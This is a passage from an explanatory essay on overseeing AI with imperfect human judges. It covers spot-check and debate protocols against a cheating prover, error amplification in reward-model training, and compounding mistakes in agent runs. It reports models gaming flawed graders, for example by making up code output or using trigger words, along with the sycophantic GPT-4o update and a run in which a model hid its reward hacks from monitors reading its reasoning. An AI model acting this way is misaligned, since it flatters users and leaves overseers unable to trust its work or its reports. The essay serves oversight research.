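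Kohli's measurements depend on questions with known answers. A developer could mix such questions into a panel's work and count how often several judges get the same one wrong. But the result applies to questions whose answers nobody knows only if the judges make similar errors on them. Those questions are usually harder, and an AI system with a stake in the outcome may have chosen them.

AISI lists the independence of evidence as a separate research problem. It worries that people will become overconfident in a claim when an AI system supports it with many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from the same source. It asks how to recognize independence in fields such as engineering or mathematics, and whether the answer differs between experimental results and conceptual arguments. It also asks whether a weaker notion of independence would still make arguments stable, and whether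 theorems like those for noisy circuits hold for arguments in natural language.

More modest measures can reduce correlation, though they don't prove that it is gone. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that an odd reaction to one wording doesn't affect every vote. Kohli estimates that even halving the correlation among the nine models would raise their worth only from 2.2 votes to 3.5.

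AISI also suggests using oversight methods such as debate to settle questions about independence. In the caffeine review, one model might cite ten trials, and its opponent might point out that four of them report on the same 200 students. A rater can check that from the articles without having a view on caffeine. Errors that come from the raters themselves are harder to expose. AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, and an opponent that points out a misconception has to persuade the people who hold it.

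## When judges are badly wrong on some questions

Raters who reject every trial without a separate control group are completely wrong on a small fraction φ of questions, and a small K does not protect against such errors. For example, a plan that reports only the last of 1,000 judgments has a K of 1, but it fails if the judge is wrong on that one question, even though φ is then only 0.1%.

### Robust plans and spot checks

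Chen and colleagues study plans that tolerate such errors. A plan in which the judge answers T questions is *φ-robust* if, for every input, changing at most φT answers never changes the final result (they write ε for φ). If a changed answer leads to different questions later, the judge answers those as usual, and only the answers changed directly count toward the limit. Because the definition covers every input, a majority rule is robust only if the inputs never include closely split literatures.

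Robustness lets a verifier check a long run without an opposing debater. One AI model, the *prover*, carries out the plan and records every question and answer. The verifier then picks q entries at random and asks the judge those questions. If no more than a fraction φ of the recorded answers differ from the judge's, the result is still right. If more than φ differ, the chance that all q checks miss them is at most (1 − φ)^q. With q = 2/φ, that chance is at most 13.5%. For φ = 5%, this takes 40 checks, whether the plan has a thousand questions or a million, and 92 checks bring the chance below 1%.

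The checks compare the prover's answers with the judge's, so they can't detect the judge's own mistakes, which also count toward the total error allowed. If at most 10% of answers can be wrong and the judge is wrong on 4%, the prover can differ from the judge on only 6%, and the number of checks rises from 20 to about 33.

Chen and colleagues also assume a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. If a single rater agrees with the recorded answer only 80% of the time, an honest prover passes all 40 checks about once in 7,500 attempts. Taking the majority answer of 39 independent raters on each question would fix this, but would require about 1,600 ratings.

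Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy as a way to make plans robust, but leave open how to turn this intuition into a theory. When a plan needs every answer to be right, repeating questions protects it against scattered random errors, but not against errors concentrated on one study. Suppose such a plan needs 1,000 answers, and a designer asks each question in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. Three wrong answers about one study can reverse the result, so the plan tolerates only two wrong answers out of 5,000. By the 2/φ rule, checking it takes 5,000 spot checks, one for every answer.

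### Checking a run with a single prover

Spot checks alone leave two gaps. The prover could record questions that the plan would never ask, or announce a result that does not follow from the answers. When no question depends on an earlier answer, Chen and colleagues close both gaps as follows:

1. The prover runs the plan and writes down the full list of questions and answers.
2. The prover and verifier carry out an *interactive proof of proximity*, which is meant to show that the list leads to the claimed result. The verifier needs to read only a few entries, and will probably reject any list that differs from every acceptable list in more than a fraction φ of its entries.
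3. The verifier names the entries it needs, and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts each of those questions to the judge and rejects if any answer differs.
4. The prover shows, with a standard interactive proof, that these are the questions the plan really asks. This is possible because working out the questions does not involve the judge.

Suppose the prover claims yes but the correct result is no. Because the computation is robust, any list that gives yes differs from the true list on more than a fraction φ of its entries. Steps 3 and 4 force the prover to reveal true entries wherever the verifier looks, so the proximity proof almost always fails. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ, where the verifier chooses σ.

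In most real plans, early answers affect later questions, so step 4 fails. To confirm that a late question is the right one, the verifier has to know the earlier answers, which came from the judge. Another proximity proof for those answers would not be enough, because it shows only that *some* list close to the true one would have led to the later question. Many lists are that close, so the prover could wait to see which entries the verifier wants and then choose the list that suits it best.

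The prover therefore has to commit itself at the start by sending a *checksum* for each round of questions, a short string calculated from the whole list for that round. Chen and colleagues use checksums from error-correcting codes, which guarantee that no two lists close to the true one have the same checksum, so the prover can defend only one list. Each round needs its own proximity proof, so ten rounds require about 30 times as many questions to the judge as one round, ignoring constants.

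A *hash tree* lets the prover commit more efficiently by condensing the whole record into a short code. The prover can later reveal any single entry and show that it belonged to the original. To change an entry afterward, the prover would have to find two records with the same code. This is believed to be infeasible, but only for provers with realistic computing power, so the guarantee is limited to them. The verifier then needs only the 2/φ random checks, however many rounds there are.

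| Setting | Questions put to the judge | Holds against |
|---|---|---|
| All questions known in advance | Order σ/φ | Any prover |
| Questions in d rounds | Order σd/φ, times logarithmic factors | Any prover |
| Any number of rounds, with a hash tree | 2/φ | Provers with limited computing power |
| Judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Provers with limited computing power |

The approach in the last row doesn't need robustness. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so comparing the prover's answers with the judge's at one random point almost always exposes a lie. But that point usually doesn't correspond to a meaningful question, so the approach suits a database better than a person.

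These counts cover only the judge's work. In the versions that hold against any prover, the verifier's computing time also grows in proportion to φT, so for a million questions and φ = 5% it is at least on the order of 50,000 steps. All the protocols also require the plan to be written as an exact circuit, and instructions in ordinary English are not. Chen and colleagues have not tested the protocols in practice, and they leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

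### Why a single prover needs some such assumption

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that no protocol of this sort can work for every plan. They consider a *random oracle*, a judge whose answers were drawn at random and then fixed, so one answer reveals nothing about another. For any length t, there is a computation of about t steps that no verifier can check with a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover at length and cheating provers have limited computing power.

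The review that reverses its verdict each time the judge says yes shows why. Suppose it has 1,000 questions and the verifier can put ten of them to the judge. A cheating prover flips the answer to one question chosen at random, and otherwise behaves exactly as an honest prover would if the flipped answer were real. This makes the verdict wrong. But in 99% of cases the verifier never asks the judge that question, so it sees the same thing as in an honest run and has no reason to reject.

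*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) compares ways around this result. Debate assumes an honest opponent, who would point to the flipped answer, and Chen and colleagues assume robustness. The paper adds a third option, in which the judge digitally signs every answer and the prover shows that every answer it uses has a valid signature. This would save little human effort, because a person would have to answer every question. A signature also proves only that the judge gave the answer, not that the answer is right.

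### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In an ordinary debate, debater A argues for a claim and debater B argues against it. An honest B can catch A misreporting the judge's answers, but nobody can appeal against the judge's own mistakes. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving suggests letting B override some of those answers. B chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction φ of questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, B can replace the judge's answer with any other.

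Suppose A argues that caffeine has no effect, and the claim seems true only because raters reject every trial without a separate control group. B can mark the questions about those trials, which make up 2% of the total, and restore the trials to the review. In general, if the judge is wrong on at most a fraction φ of questions, an honest B can correct all the mistakes, so they cannot help a false claim win. But a dishonest B can use the same power to make any 2% of the answers wrong. If both sides have unlimited computing power, A can therefore win exactly when some argument for the claim still succeeds no matter which fraction φ of the questions are answered wrongly.

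B's rule has to cover every question that could come up, and there are far too many to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of B, named Cliff, at the start and asking it whether to overrule the judge on each question. Resetting Cliff to the saved state each time keeps the answers consistent. Sampling questions and counting how many Cliff would mark for overruling shows whether B has stayed within the limit, without any human effort. But Cliff has to predict in advance where the judge is likely to be wrong. Irving would prefer to build the rule up as the debate proceeds, but does not see how, because different branches of the argument can involve overlapping questions.

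### Which questions to count

A wrong fraction means little without a specified set of questions. Irving distinguishes a *natural* distribution, such as the questions people normally face, from the *induced* distribution of questions that trained debaters actually bring to the judge, which can be very different. If people are wrong on 2% of a million ordinary questions, a debate that asks 1,000 questions could draw all of them from the 20,000 that people get wrong. Debaters trained to win have a reason to look for those questions, so an accurate measurement of φ on ordinary questions does not show that the debate is safe.

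Developers can at least run the trained debaters and observe the distribution of questions that results. But they would still have to find out how often people are wrong on those questions, and further training could change which questions come up.

One reader asked how to measure φ without known right answers. Irving replied that in some cases a team of experts with plenty of time can give better answers than an ordinary judge, and comparing the two gives a rough estimate, provided that developers know which questions to sample. Otherwise, developers could raise φ until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. Irving concedes that this "isn't amazing." It finds the largest φ at which the system is still useful, which may be well below the judge's actual error rate. If the system is useful only up to a φ of 2% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the guarantee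 fails, and the procedure would not reveal this.

Another objection is that B may be able to overrule every answer that matters. The reader imagined a judge who knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and a debate about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so B could mark every one of them and defeat a true claim. To do this, B must choose the rule after seeing the claim, as happens in the version with Cliff, because B is copied only after the debate's question is known. The caffeine review has the same problem, since its 1,000 questions are only 0.1% of a million questions about studies, and with φ = 2% B could overrule every answer in it.

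Counting φ over the questions in a single run, as Chen and colleagues do, would solve this, because B could then change only 20 of the 1,000 answers. But it requires a much stronger assumption, that people are wrong on at most 2% of the questions in every run. An average of 2% guarantees only that at most one run in five has 10% or more wrong answers, and those runs could all be on the same topic. Counting φ over a narrower set of questions therefore protects narrow true claims that a broad count would leave unprotected, but it makes φ harder to estimate.

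### How often people stay wrong after a debate

φ would matter less if a good debate could correct people's misconceptions. Carro and colleagues tested this on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic airliners and images of black holes. They asked each participant which of two general statements was true, for example, whether or not people have built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked about two more specific statements, written so that believing the false general statement would make the false specific one more plausible. Participants read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the specific statements, and answered again. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, participants questioned a single model that argued for one assigned statement, true or false.

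| Group | Participants | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

People with the false general belief initially scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, a clear sign of systematic error. Debate helped them most, though this subgroup was too small for its gain to be statistically significant on its own. Across both groups, 19 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, people were no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

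Debate therefore reduced the systematic error without removing it. More than half of those who started with the false belief were still wrong afterward, and combining their votes would not have helped. When Carro and colleagues sorted participants into groups of three, groups where most members held the false belief were right 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% for groups where most held the true one. Confidence only partly indicated accuracy, since a quarter of the judgments people made with a confidence of at least 85 were wrong.

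AI judges were less consistent. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold the false general belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instruction is a poor substitute for a real misconception, so these figures are weak evidence about the models' own errors.

Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics and wrote plausible false statements without having experts check them, so the 42% of human answers that were wrong after a debate is not an estimate of φ for ordinary questions. On the other hand, the debaters had to defend the statements they were given, and debaters who could choose which questions to bring to the judge might cause more errors. Carro and colleagues note that their results describe average cases rather than the worst ones.

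### Errors that add up to false confidence

The consequences could be serious if AI systems take over much of the research on whether later AI systems are safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies the next. The results feed into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

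Bowkis and colleagues locate the difficulty in "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a much more capable one. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the errors they notice. A reviewer's error rate may be much lower on human research than on research that an AI system has optimized for approval, which resembles the gap between natural and induced questions. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under study that it is being tested.

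A set of individually sound papers can still lead to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but that all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors were independent, all ten papers would be misleading about once in ten million cases. But if the shared theory has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten papers fail when it is, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. Measuring the error correlation γ between pairs of papers might not reveal the problem, since a group of results can depend on one another even when no two are correlated.

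In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because the first sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous system. They don't think current forms of debate solve the problem either, since even when an assessment is broken into smaller questions, someone must still judge how far the answers depend on one another.

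They don't measure how often such errors occur, but they suggest two ways to do it. Researchers could give agents research projects that are already finished, so the right conclusions are known, but too recent to be in the agents' training data. They could also use tasks that experts can judge reliably and other people can't, and measure how much each oversight method helps the non-experts. Either approach would give an estimate of φ on difficult research questions, but only on those that some human can already answer.

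## Training on slightly wrong feedback

Developers also use human judgments to train models, so slight errors in those judgments change the model itself. When a process verifier guides a generator, its errors can affect only the text it scores, but an error in training carries over to every task the model later performs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give answers scores that predict people's choices. Further training then makes the main model more likely to write answers that score well. An error in the judgments therefore passes into the scores and then into the model's behavior, and it can grow at both stages.

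### From judgments to rewards

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with a probability p that depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), or equivalently r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If half the raters prefer A to B, the gap in reward between the two options is 0, and if 51% do, it is 0.04. But if agreement rises from 99% to 99.9%, the gap grows from 4.6 to 6.9. The slope of the gap is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer A. This slope is 4 at even odds and 101 at 99%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1, so this step has no finite Lipschitz constant. Such strong preferences are also hard to estimate from ratings. A sample of 100 raters is unanimous 37% of the time when the true share is 99%, and 90% of the time when it is 99.9%.

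Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how this affects pairs that nobody compared. Suppose 99% of raters prefer summary A of the caffeine literature to a poor summary C, and 98% prefer summary B to C. The reward gaps are 4.6 and 3.9, so A leads B by 0.7, and the model predicts that 67% of people would prefer A to B. Now suppose two reward models train on the same data but learn slightly different figures for A against C, 99.99% and 98.01%. By the formula, the first predicts that 99.5% of people would prefer A to B, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first.)

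At the original figures, a small change in one preference changes the other by more than 20 times as much. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every smooth preference model based on score differences can be this sensitive. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a factor above 10 requires two lopsided comparisons, which make up about 0.3% of all possible pairs of probabilities. But lopsided comparisons are common when raters see good answers next to poor ones. Asking raters to compare A with B directly would avoid the problem.

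### From rewards to behavior

Training usually limits how far the model can move from its starting point, called the *reference policy*. It maximizes the average reward minus β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. The best policy under this rule gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose every reward is wrong by at most δ. The relative odds of two answers then change by a factor of at most e^(2δ/β), which happens when the reward model overrates one by δ and underrates the other by δ. The probability of any single answer changes by at most the same factor. (Applying the limit for single probabilities twice would give e^(4δ/β) for the odds, but Z cancels, so the true limit is lower.)

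With β = δ = 0.05, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If two answers are equally good and the model would otherwise write them equally often, it can end up writing the overrated one 88% of the time.

Together, the two stages multiply the odds of A over B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer A. For β = 0.05 the exponent is 20, so if p rises from 50% to 51%, the model goes from writing A half the time to 69% of the time. Near even odds, K for this step is therefore 1/β, or 20. A rise in p from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by 10^20 but has no visible effect, because B had already almost disappeared. Strong preferences matter mainly through indirect comparisons. In the example with three summaries, one reward model would produce a policy that writes A and B about equally often, and the other would produce a policy that almost never writes B.

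If a task has T steps and its reward is the sum of T step rewards, each wrong by up to δ, the total can be wrong by up to Tδ, and the limit on the odds becomes e^(2Tδ/β). With β = δ = 0.05, that is about 485 million for 10 steps and 10^87 for 100. These limits are for the odds between the most overrated run and the most underrated one. If the model chooses between two equally good options at each of 100 steps, and the reward model always overrates one by 0.05 and underrates the other by 0.05, the model takes the overrated option about 88 times instead of 50.

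The damage grows much more slowly than the odds. Measured with the correct rewards, the trained policy falls short of the best achievable reward minus penalty by at most 2Tδ. The wrong scores can overstate the trained policy's reward by at most Tδ and understate the best policy's by at most Tδ. If the shortfall were larger than 2Tδ, the best policy would still have scored higher in training, and training would have chosen it. But this limit holds only if the error is at most δ on every possible answer, and developers can measure errors only on samples.

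### A reward model that is accurate on average

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model with a low average error on its training data can still produce a bad policy. A low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the data distribution. For any fixed error above zero, some distributions allow a policy far worse than the best one. Similar problems remain when training penalizes distance from the reference policy.

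Suppose one caffeine summary in 10,000 cites a large trial that does not exist. It should get a reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1 because raters find the trial impressive. Every other summary correctly gets 0.5. The average error is 0.0001, yet training with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of a fabricated trial by e^10, or about 22,000. As a result, 69% of the new model's summaries contain one.

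If the reference policy invents a trial only once in a million summaries, the share of summaries with an invented trial after training is about 2%. Halving β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, raises that share to 99.8%. The harder the developer trains against the reward model, the more accurate it therefore has to be. A cloned policy drifts into unfamiliar situations by accident, but reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward them whenever the reward model overrates what the policy does there.

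### Random grading errors

Researchers can best measure these effects where they know the right answers, as in mathematics and programming. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program or a second model marks each answer right or wrong. A common training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average grades more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a threshold for learning from a grader that makes random mistakes. Let J be the probability that the grader accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If p is the model's probability of answering a question wrongly, then in their simplified version of GRPO

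dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the grades. If J is positive, p falls toward 0. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, p rises toward 1. A grader that rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, so the model should still learn everything, only more slowly. When the grader makes both kinds of mistake equally often, learning turns into decline at an error rate of 50%.

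Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, adding random errors to the grades, and found the same boundary at J = 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists the final scores at J = 0.3. They were 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for correct grades. A model that learns more slowly thus finishes with a lower score if training stops at a fixed point.

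With a KL penalty, even unlimited training does not make up for grading errors. Right answers receive only J more reward than wrong ones on average, so by the formula for the best policy, training multiplies their odds by e^(J/β) instead of e^(1/β). Suppose the model starts out right 1% of the time and β is 0.05. With correct grades it ends up almost always right, but with J = 0.3 it stops at about 80%. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Part of that drop may come from other training settings.

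In other experiments, models tolerated wrong grades better. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the grades on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. With correct grades, it reached 75.85%. The model learned nothing when they reversed half the grades. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only a delay.

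*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for 25 combinations of error rates on programming tasks. The best score during training was 0.892 when the grader made each kind of mistake 5% of the time, 0.851 at 40% and 0.781 at 50%. Nearly all these runs used the same random seed, so small differences mean little. At 50% the grades carry no information about which answers are right, so the 0.781 may reflect what the model could already do before training.

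Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so researchers may be overestimating how well training tolerates noisy feedback.

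### Systematic grading errors

A model can learn to trigger or avoid a grading mistake that recurs on a recognizable kind of answer, but random mistakes give it no pattern to learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, starting with a perfect grader and adding one kind of error at a time. With correct grades, the models improved from about 20% to 90% accuracy.

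| Grader's error | What the model learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Nothing about the mistakes | Mostly delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | To write in Chinese, or to fool the language detector | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To open with "Certainly" and mostly reason correctly | Plateau |
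| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with correct grades, 64.3% when any answer containing "Certainly" earned full marks, and 0.6% when any answer containing "python" did. Answers that opened with "Certainly" still contained sound arithmetic, but the code that came with "python" served no purpose because the model could not run it.

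The size of the initial error did not predict the outcome. When the grader accepted answers within a fixed distance on either side of the right one, accuracy stopped improving early. Egashira and colleagues then halved this range, so that the grader accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. The grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final results were worse, probably because its mistakes all pushed the model in the same direction. Ranking the two graders by a bound based on ε would have put them in the wrong order.

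Using a correct grader at every tenth step meant that training which would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse took a correct grader at every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Expert checks during training may therefore help even when infrequent, but they don't necessarily stop the model from producing the trigger.

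Graders used in practice show both patterns. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that wrongly approved answers with certain opening phrases. After training against it, 94.26% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points without lowering accuracy on new problems, because the model did not learn to exploit the gaps. Zhu and Kang replaced some or all of the answer key with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the wrong share grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%.

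The threshold for real judges seems to be above J = 0. In one study in the review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A judge that is right 81% of the time would normally have a clearly positive J, so random errors alone should only have slowed learning.

A judge's accuracy can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That measurement did not involve training, but it suggests that an error rate measured before training can understate the rate later on.

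Rad and colleagues' equation describes a single question, so J can be high on average but negative on some questions. Suppose raters grade a model's verdicts on caffeine trials, and 95% of the raters reject sound trials that lack a separate control group. On those trials, raters approve the right verdict 5% of the time and the wrong one 95% of the time, so J is −0.9 and the model learns the raters' mistake. Lv and colleagues' model improved despite reversed grades on 40% of questions, but those questions presumably had nothing in common that the model could learn. Raters' misconceptions, however, usually concern a recognizable type of question.

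### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

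The KL formula shows how a modest bias could have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new signal has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward and rates agreeable answers 0.5 too high. Their total reward is then 0.05 too high, and with β = 0.05 the odds of an agreeable answer rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If two other changes each add the same bias, the combined factor is about 20.

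OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because some of them shared the bias. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

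The case shows that a plausible human signal can noticeably change a widely used model, and that tests may miss the change. It does not show how sensitive the model was to the users' bias, because OpenAI gives neither the size of that bias nor the weights of the reward signals. OpenAI also changed several things at once, and describes its explanation as an early assessment. The ratings may have been badly biased on some kinds of conversation rather than slightly wrong on all of them.

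### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and developers read these thoughts to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In October 2026, in connection with *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model.

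During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

A grader that detects shortcuts by reading the model's descriptions of them wrongly approves the ones the model doesn't mention. Omitting a shortcut then works like the trigger words in the arithmetic experiments, but it also hides the evidence developers need to notice the problem. Anyone who monitored this run only through the model's reasoning would have seen fewer signs of hacking, even though hacking was probably increasing.

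In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty also caused the 26% rise in hacking, since hacking can increase during training for other reasons. The case shows only the direction of the change in one small run. Estimating the sensitivity, K, would take several runs with penalties of different sizes.

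## Measured errors in long chains of thought and agent runs

The simplest model of a long run gives every step the same chance p of being right. If the steps are independent and any mistake is fatal, a run of T steps succeeds with probability p^T. Success falls to 50% at a length of

T = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Halving the error rate doubles the length, so moving from 99% to 99.5% accuracy, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, lets a model finish tasks twice as long.

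The formula describes the most fragile kind of plan, where every answer must be right. It also assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Experiments with language models contradict both assumptions, though not always in the same direction.

### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep carrying out a plan when they were given both the plan and all the knowledge it required. The prompt gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

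Seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but larger models went many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for mistakes to appear in more than half of the runs.

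The models fell short partly because they became less accurate during the run. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting an answer as right if the model added the correct number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. This score would have stayed level if the models had made mistakes at a constant rate, but it fell as the run went on.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

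The models' accuracy might fall because longer text is harder to process, whatever it contains, or because their own earlier mistakes lead them to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone does some harm. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict how a text continues, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one. If so, the cause is different from that in a cloned driving policy, which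 gets worse after a mistake because its training data didn't include the resulting situation.

Earlier errors did not reduce the accuracy of models trained to reason before answering. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on had about the same accuracy at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Their setup also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning that remained did not refer back to previous answers.

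Models that do not reason also lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the prompt. This works because the task needs only the current total from earlier turns. The million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment likewise did not need the full history. In a caffeine review where later steps depend on why the model excluded a study, it could not discard its history as freely.

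Other remedies helped less. Asking Gemma3 models to recheck their total at each turn helped at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved with rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Majority voting gave Gemma3-12B only a marginal gain, even when it used as many tokens as written-out reasoning would have.

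Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the most words each model could add up at once while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to about one mistake in 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably go further.

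Adding numbers is very different from what agents do, so Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks, using runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). Typically the agent repeated an early mistake until it could no longer succeed. They caution that judging whether a step in such a run is correct is partly subjective.

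A constant error rate can still be a fair approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyzes 10,664 agent runs and compares three simple curves for how success falls with length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was the curve in which each extra step reduces success by the same factor. In the rest, success tended to stay high until a critical length and then drop. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model.

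### Time horizons and half-lives

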